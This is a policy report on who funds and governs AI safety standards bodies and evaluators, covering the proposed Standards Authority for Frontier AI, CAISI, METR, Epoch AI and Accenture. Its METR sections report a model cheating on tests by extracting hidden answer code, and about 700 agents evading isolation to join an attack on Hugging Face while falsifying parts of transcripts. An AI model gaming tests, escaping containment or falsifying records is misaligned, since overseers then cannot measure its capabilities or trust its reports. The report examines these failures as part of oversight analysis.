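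The trials' observable features did not explain the gap, but Oostrom found that publication bias was important, with unwelcome results less likely to be published. Pre-registration, in which researchers publicly describe a trial before they know its outcome, may therefore correct much of the problem even if the company still pays. The Health Effects Institute has a similar safeguard, a rule that it publishes every result. For a body that cannot find another source of income, strict publication rules may be the most useful reform.

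Sharing the cost with another funder may also help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. But companies may keep their most promising products for trials they fund and control alone, and the most cited trials are not typical.

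### A levy on listed companies

The United States funds the supervision of company accounts through a compulsory levy rather than voluntary contributions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. As Duflo and colleagues note, the board decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also imposed an annual levy on listed companies to fund both the oversight board and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards. Each company's share depends on its market value, so a company that dislikes a new standard cannot pay less in response.

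The Act's levy gives the people who check auditors a secure income, but each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat's control group did. An auditor can therefore still lose a client by displeasing it. Three former heads of the SEC told Congress that companies should have to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Oversight should make auditors more careful, as the rechecks probably did in Gujarat, but none of the studies described above tested whether the American levy made company accounts more accurate.

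### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows what a levy can change. Suppose an examiner inspects five companies and earns $1 million a year in fees. The largest company pays $600,000 and the other four pay $100,000 each. A quarter of every fee is profit. The examiner finds a serious fault at the largest company and has to decide whether to report it.

If the examiner reports the fault, there is a 50 per cent chance that the company will go elsewhere. The examiner would then lose $150,000 of profit a year, or $750,000 over five years, so its expected loss from reporting is $375,000. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will find out, which would cost it $2 million in fines and lost business. Its expected loss from silence is therefore $100,000, so it is financially better off keeping quiet.

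The examiner would make the opposite decision about a small company. Losing that client would cost $25,000 of profit a year, so the expected loss from reporting is only $62,500. An examiner with one dominant client may therefore be honest about all the others and cite those findings as evidence of its independence. In a related pattern, S&P's ratings rose for the bonds that brought in the most money.

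Now suppose a law makes the five companies pay the same amounts through a fixed levy and stops them from choosing a different examiner. The examiner still earns $1 million, 60 per cent of it from the largest company. But reporting a fault no longer puts any of that money at risk, while keeping quiet is as dangerous as before.

| Situation | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of keeping quiet | Cheaper choice |
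|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company can leave | $375,000 | $100,000 | Keep quiet |
| Small company can leave | $62,500 | $100,000 | Report |
| Fixed levy, any company | $0 | $100,000 | Report |
| Largest company can leave, but the chance of discovery is 20 per cent | $375,000 | $400,000 | Report |

In the last row, more frequent checks are just enough to produce honest reporting without any change in who pays. The Gujarat experiment therefore cannot show whether the central pool or the rechecks had the larger effect. Either alone might have been enough for some auditors, while others might have needed both.

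A levy also gives the examiner no reason to look hard for faults. If the examiner saves $200,000 a year by skipping inspections, its income stays the same and the faults it misses go unreported. A company that is free to leave can at least dismiss a lazy or incompetent examiner. Under a levy, somebody else needs the power to dismiss the examiner and must check its work often enough to know when to do so.

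### From auditors to convenors

The Gujarat auditors, the rating agencies and the drug researchers all made claims that others could test. The colleges could measure the same chimney again, bonds eventually defaulted or did not, and a second team could compare the same two drugs. These findings apply most directly to organisations that test AI models for a fee. Guidance that a convenor writes with its members can't be checked in the same way. A lenient threshold may reflect the members' influence or an honest view of the risk, and often nobody can tell which until something goes wrong.

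When members can leave a convenor, its staff still have a reason to avoid offending them, but the size of the effect in these studies cannot be used to predict its size elsewhere. An 80 per cent fall in false pollution reports does not mean that a levy would make an AI safety standard 80 per cent less biased, even if such bias could be measured.

A levy also needs a government to impose it, and companies that cannot withhold their money can lobby that government to reduce the levy or overrule an unwelcome standard. In the worked example, a 20 per cent cut would cost the examiner $200,000 a year. All five companies would benefit, so they would have good reason to ask for the cut together.

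Hiring is a harder problem, because an examiner needs people who understand the industry, and many of them will have worked in it. An inspector who earns $150,000 and hopes for a $300,000 job at the largest company has a reason to treat that company gently, however the examiner is funded. Rules could make staff wait a year or two before taking such a job, but that would deter some of the best candidates from becoming inspectors.

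## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards for companies that build the most capable models. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He wanted industry to fund most of it and the US government to supervise it. The White House considered a similar plan but did not adopt it, and the three companies reportedly now intend to go ahead without government supervision.

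### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called on the United States to establish a standards body for frontier AI. The body would operate under federal oversight as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. He named FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, as the model. The board would include "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". He did not say how many of these members it would have, who would appoint them, or how many seats the companies would have.

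A model would count as frontier if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The body would choose the benchmarks and update them as models improved. Its rules could cover open models, which anyone may download and run, and foreign models. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model a week before launch and still comply. The body would test models for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology. It could also test AI agents for deception and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

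Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could release a model in the United States only if it passed them. Hassabis thought this stage could follow quickly, but he gave no date and did not say who would decide that the tests were ready. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on safety, criticised the voluntary approach, though he understood the practical case for it. Bengio wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

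The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it should have enough expertise to write "held-out" tests, which the developers have not seen. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to tighten its demands if the risks grew, and even to coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

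### Why industry would pay

Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry because the body would need a lot of it to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, agree that people who can test frontier models properly are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. Nguyen and Tabassi, who both used to hold senior AI posts in the US government, have seen the problem from within government.

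But this is an argument for a large budget, and Congress could require companies to fund one through a levy, as it did with listed companies for accounting standards. Hassabis does not say whether payment would be compulsory, how the companies would divide the cost, or what would happen if one stopped paying. His comparison with FINRA suggests that the fee would be compulsory, at least once the tests were.

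### How the federal overseer dropped out

The proposal quickly won support from rivals. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who used to lead the Trump administration's work on AI, generally opposes regulating technology but preferred this idea to direct government regulation. His support may have helped in Washington, though it may also have worried people who want strict rules.

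Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the SEC would oversee the new body, as it oversees FINRA. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. This made it a convenient choice, even though its expertise is in securities. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes a Treasury proposal for a body that would report to a Treasury official, so the plan may have changed later.

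The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations could be right, and both come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, an American technology news site. According to the same sources, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

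The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing the idea before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

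Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead "without government oversight". They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, has called on the United States to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The private authority may therefore be OpenAI's second choice, although the company could also safely call for a regulator if it did not expect to get one.

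By early December 2026 there was no reliable report that the Authority had launched, and none of its budget, board or members.

### What the Authority would do and who might run it

Apart from OpenAI's confirmation, nearly everything reported about the Authority rests on The Information's unnamed sources, and the companies could still change it. Li lists four tasks that the sources described:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
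- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- accredit the organisations and individuals who audit developers

The work on existing promises could be valuable, because a promise to test for severe risks means little until somebody defines an adequate test. But the companies that made the promises would strongly influence the definitions, and could choose demanding ones or ones that only require what they already do.

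Accreditation might give the Authority more power than its other tasks. An auditor that needed accreditation to win business would have good reason not to offend the Authority, so companies that controlled the Authority would have some influence over any auditor they could hire. However, the first auditors may start work before the Authority exists. Under a separate accord with the White House, companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

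For chief executive and chair, the companies' working group discussed four people, on Li's account:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody had formally approached some of the candidates, and some may no longer be under consideration. ETV Bharat, also citing The Information's sources, reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar.

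Choosing leaders who have served both parties would help to protect the Authority from a change of government, but would not make it independent of the companies. Both scientific candidates have ties that could create conflicts of interest. Christiano helps to oversee one of the developers, and Barnes runs an organisation that the Authority might have to accredit. A rule against all such ties might exclude most people who understand the subject. Requiring the adviser to give up their other post would be more practical and would place no burden on the companies.

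### The two designs compared

The five questions show how much the companies have left open, and how much Hassabis did.

| Question | Hassabis's body | The planned Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and who can stop paying? | Mostly industry. He does not say whether payment would be compulsory. | No reported arrangement. Without a law, a company could presumably stop paying. |
| Who governs? | A board with independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight | A board of unknown make-up, without government oversight |
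| Who chooses what is studied? | The body, at first in consultation with developers and later with tests of its own | The Authority would choose the standards and benchmarks. It may not run any tests. |
| Who decides what is published? | He encourages developers to publish details of their models, but does not say who would publish test results. | It would set rules for reporting incidents. Nobody has reported what the public would see. |
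| What follows from an adverse finding? | At first, nothing compulsory. Later, the developer could not release the model in the United States. | No reported penalty |

The loss of the overseer matters most when a model fails a test. Suppose that three weeks before launch, testers find that a new model can break into hospital computers. In the final stage of Hassabis's design, the developer could not release the model in the United States until it passed. Under the Authority, as far as anyone has reported, the developer could launch on time, even if the other members protested or expelled it.

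No private body could have kept the model off the market by itself, since that takes a law or a government order. The voluntary first stage of Hassabis's design would have looked much like the Authority. But developers would have known a compulsory stage was coming, so they would have had more reason to take the early tests seriously.

A federal overseer would also have been a second principal, which the Authority would answer to alongside the companies, as FINRA answers to the SEC. Without one, nobody outside the companies would have comparable power over the Authority. Unless its founders give outsiders real power on the board, it will fail Guston's test of accountability to both sides, as the Frontier Model Forum does, and its work will have larger consequences than the Forum's.

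Government involvement would also have helped with secrecy. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that tests of frontier models will produce findings that are sensitive for national security. A body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A private authority could hire good security staff, but it would probably still depend on the government for warnings about foreign intelligence services.

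### Who gets to write the rules

Many critics object to the conflict of interest. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called Hassabis's essay a "self-serving roadmap", and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner thought self-regulation would inevitably create such conflicts, as Kahn reports. Both were criticising the version with a federal overseer, so their objection applies more strongly to the Authority.

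Putting independent people on the board would help, though perhaps not permanently. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a worry they call "composition drift", that the interests of the public members of FINRA's board change while they serve. An independent AI expert might, for example, join the board and later start advising a company that supplies one of the developers. Regular checks on members' interests would catch this if somebody outside the board carried them out.

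The developers can reply that they know their own models best and would all suffer from a catastrophe, as nuclear operators would from a serious accident. This is a fair argument for letting them help write the standards, but not for giving them the final say, which even nuclear operators share with a federal regulator.

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company outside the group, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding what they are. Cohere competes with all three companies in the group, so both Gomez and those companies have a commercial interest in who decides.

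Developers of open models could be the worst affected. Li reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. They would then face rules that their competitors had written without them. Such rules could favour closed models without anybody intending it. Hassabis, for example, wanted developers to fix dangerous weaknesses after release, which they cannot do for copies that people have already downloaded.

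That is also a reason to test open models especially carefully before release, so a fair standard might still be hard on them. Hassabis's answer was to give open-source representatives seats on the board. It isn't known whether the Authority will do the same, but it would be the simplest way to answer Gomez.

The word "cartel" also raises a legal problem. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell risk breaking antitrust law, and a coordinated slowdown could look very much like such an agreement, even if the reason for it is good. Agreeing on a testing method is much safer, especially if rivals can take part and adoption is voluntary. Nobody has reported that the Authority would coordinate a slowdown. If its founders want it to, they will probably need the government's permission, which a federal overseer might have helped them get.

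A more open process for writing standards already exists. In June 2026 ANSI, which accredits American standards committees, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join the INCITS project on frontier AI (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). That committee could write a standard with broader support than one from the Authority. But the invitation describes a framework for managing risk, so somebody else would still have to test the models.

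### Whether a private authority would take the place of a law

If the companies appear to be dealing with the problem, Congress may feel less pressure to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that any federal system needs mandatory standards that the government ultimately sets. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight must not write them. It adds that developers broke some of their safety commitments over the past year, which is a good reason not to rely on new ones.

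Defenders of the Authority can answer that Congress was not about to pass a law anyway. It was making slow progress before the November elections, and the White House was not pushing for new rules. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model, but still thought such a body might be the closest thing to regulation under the current administration. A private standard could also give legislators something to build on. Gadinis claims that the European Union's AI Act copied the companies' internal systems almost intact. He may be exaggerating, but legislators who start from a private text could adopt its weaknesses along with its expertise.

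The Authority's standards may also be partly enforceable without a new law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that once a company has made a public promise under the White House accord, the Federal Trade Commission could punish it for breaking that promise. The same reasoning would apply to a company that publicly promised to follow the Authority's standards. This would allow action against companies that broke the standards, but not against a company that faithfully followed a weak one.

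Punishment after the event also comes too late for the harms that worry people most. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that liability and compensation work only when somebody can pay for the damage, and that nobody could after a catastrophe. It therefore calls for licensing and independent tests before release. This is a strong argument for giving someone the power to stop a release, which the voluntary Authority would not have.

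### A public regulator and the trouble at CAISI

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a federal agency like the government's aviation regulator, which certifies new aircraft and can ground unsafe ones. Unlike the Authority, the agency could stop a company from releasing a model. Anthropic is helping to plan the Authority, a private body, although Amodei has argued for a public one.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes another public design. A federal regulator would write the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The standards could never fall below a level already set, and if a threat developed faster than the standards, the government could step in under emergency powers, subject to prompt court review. The ban on lowering standards would stop an official friendly to the industry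 from quietly weakening them, but it would also make it hard to drop a requirement that turned out to be useless.

The United States already has a public body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that developers currently decide for each release whether to give outside testers access, which they grant under confidentiality agreements. Public funding does not make a tester fully independent, because a company that dislikes the tester's findings can withhold its next model.

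According to Li, some members of the companies' working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models, and want the Authority to add its own tests. People in the industry have also questioned CAISI's technical expertise. They may well be right, but if CAISI lacks money, Congress could give it more. The two bodies might also duplicate each other's work, or a developer might choose whichever was easier to satisfy. The group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the testing.

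CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The Trump administration replaced its first choice as director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his departure left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head. Arvind Raman, who runs the institute that houses CAISI, took over temporarily.

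Fall gave no reason for leaving. Kahn reports a belief that CAISI had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI policy. Burns's removal raised a different problem, about neutrality. People who know frontier models well have often worked for a frontier developer. An administration could reasonably see that as a conflict of interest, but excluding one company's former staff can also look like a political decision about that company. A public body can still be suspected of favouring one side, including the president's.

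### A standards board beyond the president's reach

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this problem rules out a federal regulator. On his reading, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* made every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. President Trump has posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He could dismiss any official in charge of an AI agency at will.

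Gadinis sees more promise in the procedures that companies already have. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of its AI since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company followed its procedures. Gadinis therefore wants a written standard and auditors who check each developer against it.

His model is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his word, a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board separated the people who wrote the standards from the industry that paid for them. Its members worked full time, gave up their positions at accounting firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities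 regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

The strongest part of this design is the limited veto, which lets regulators keep out a candidate who seems too close to industry but does not let them order the board to change a standard. Because several governments share the veto, no single president controls it. An AI standards board built this way could take industry money with less risk than the planned Authority, because its members would not work for the developers or depend on them for their next job, at least while they served.

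But the accountants reformed their committee because the SEC could refuse to recognise their rules. If Gadinis is right that American agencies now answer to the White House, the SEC could make a similar threat against an AI body only with the president's support. European regulators might make that threat instead, because American developers want to sell in Europe. Without such a threat, the Authority could remain a club for as long as its members wanted.

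Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that other governments would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and they expect resistance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo. They add that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Giving foreign regulators a say over appointments might reassure other governments, but the Authority would need a wider remit to address the public's concerns.

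### Which parts industry should pay for

The Council on Foreign Relations article addresses funding most directly. Its first condition is that three jobs be separated and independently financed from the start: defining what counts as safe and tested, building the testing equipment, and evaluating the models. Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for the definitions. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that already serves the industry.

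This largely meets Hassabis's reason for wanting industry money, since the companies could still buy the expensive computing power that large tests need. Writing a standard takes skilled people and a lot of time but far less computing, so a government or a foundation could more easily afford it. The division also limits the harm that industry money can do. A company that helps to buy the computers cannot easily make a threshold more lenient, although it could still obstruct an awkward test by refusing to pay for the equipment.

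Finding neutral money that lasts would be harder. The Environmental Protection Agency's reduced grants to the Health Effects Institute show how quickly public support can shrink, and philanthropists who fund AI safety often have strong views about AI's risks. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want no AI company's money to influence the standards. Read strictly, their condition would rule out even a levy that no company could reduce or withhold. That seems too cautious, since American accounting standards already depend on such a levy.

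## Evaluators and auditors of AI developers: who pays them and who lets them in

A safety standard has little effect unless outsiders check whether a company meets it. In AI, a few small organisations do most of this checking. Some charge the developer and others rely on donations, but all of them need the developer's permission to access unreleased models, internal records and staff.

### How METR pays its way

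METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in California that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. According to its website, it relies on donations, has not accepted funding from any AI company, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a little more from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *Featured Research* adds that the organisation takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

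METR can be strict with developers because it clearly does not need their fees to survive. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, and received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new commitments may cover several years.

Critics still question METR's independence, including David Sacks, the former White House adviser who preferred Hassabis's plan over direct regulation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's ban on gifts, as summarised on its website, covers developers' employees but does not mention their investors. A donor with shares in one developer might want METR to be gentle with that company or hard on its rivals.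 Extending the ban to large shareholders would answer part of the criticism.

METR accepts free use of developers' models. When it investigated the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits, equal to about 3 per cent of the contributions METR received in 2024. METR could presumably pay for that much computing itself now, but it could not have bought the other things OpenAI provided, such as the records of what the agents had done.

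### What METR still needs from developers

A developer cannot cut METR's income, but it can withhold its next model from METR or from CAISI, the government's testing centre. METR lists 22 risk assessments that it published between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a developer. The three it did alone all concerned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

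In June 2026 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the report as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

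The test results were also hard to interpret. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under examination.

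METR got much deeper access after the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, and none of them took payment from OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

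OpenAI nevertheless limited both the investigation and what could be published. It chose the dates the investigation would cover and left out earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems, and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

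Those conclusions were embarrassing for OpenAI. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the team examined. An evaluator that depends on access can therefore still publish unfavourable findings. However, OpenAI had already made many details of the incident public, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. It thus had less to gain from keeping investigators out than if the failure had been secret.

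Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings. An auditor with hundreds of clients can risk offending one of them, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to two or three has little left to evaluate, even if it is well funded.

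On 28 July, the day before the investigators first arrived at OpenAI, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said outsiders should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At present a developer can refuse any of these. A commenter on the copy of the report on LessWrong, an online forum, blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should compel companies to admit investigators after a serious enough incident.

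### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

Evaluators can also give developers access to their tests in return for money. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, did this with FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024.

OpenAI had paid for the problems, but Epoch did not say so at first. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at about the same time. Most people learned of the funding only in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

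OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company that has the answers can benefit without training on them, for example by trying several versions of a model and announcing the score of the one that does best. Readers who took the o3 score for an independent measurement did not know to allow for this.

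Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch promised to be clearer with them about funding and access in future. It also arranged a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent, which suggests that it was willing to publish an unflattering figure about a company that had paid it. The lower score does not show that OpenAI's original score was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version.

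Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Publishing such a list costs almost nothing. An evaluator should list its clients as well as its donors, because a list of donations would omit companies that commission tests.

### Evaluators that charge

Anthropic will pay Accenture, a large consulting company, to check its models. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test the models' safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether they act as Anthropic intends. When Anthropic announced the arrangement on 18 September 2026, it said it would fund the work directly because the matter was urgent. In the long term, it thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources", which would be closer to a levy. AFP reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least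 $1 billion in the effort over five years.

Accenture can provide far more people than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. It therefore earns more when its customers trust products like Anthropic's.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for a "meaningfully independent" evaluator. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, and it should have no other significant business with them and accept no reward that depends on its findings. A flat fee nominally meets the last condition, but a developer can still deny the next contract to an evaluator that displeases it.

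AI developers already pay evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside assessors. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates them with money or subsidised computing, whether or not their results are favourable. METR is unusual in not accepting the money.

Investors see a growing market for AI evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. A company that has just raised money and hired staff would find it harder to take that risk than a charity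 with several years' donations in hand.

### AVERI and its levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits of frontier developers but does not sell them. Its founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch. The donors include employees of leading AI companies, whose gifts METR would have to refuse, and the AI Underwriting Company, which presumably stands to gain if audits become common. AVERI does not judge individual developers, so nobody can pay it for a favourable verdict, but donors could still influence what sort of audit it recommends.

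Brundage and more than 30 other specialists have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At Level 1, which roughly matches current practice, outsiders examine a system for a limited time with restricted access. At Level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues call this "treaty-grade", meaning that countries could base an international agreement on it. The levels are useful because a developer could otherwise use the same phrase, "independently audited", for a two-week review and a far deeper one.

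Higher levels require access that developers have good reasons to restrict. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's website, proposes a secure enclave, a closed computing environment where auditors can examine confidential material. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis team worked with Harvard's data in much the same way. An enclave would make it harder for developers to refuse access by citing the risk of leaks, but they would still decide what to put inside.

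Brundage does not expect companies to submit to deeper audits out of goodwill. He thinks insurers could demand an audit before they cover an AI company or a business that relies on that company's models. Nuclear insurers used INPO's reports this way in the 1980s.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in his essay of 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow. An embedded evaluator has access similar to an employee's, so it can watch a model develop during training and ask the engineers about it, which an evaluator that receives a finished model shortly before release cannot do.

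The companies found it harder to agree on publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

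The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR works with several competing developers. One proposal was to bar staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems a fair precaution. Another was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work, which could discourage other employees from talking to them. A fact such as how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so even an honest redaction can remove something the public needs to know.

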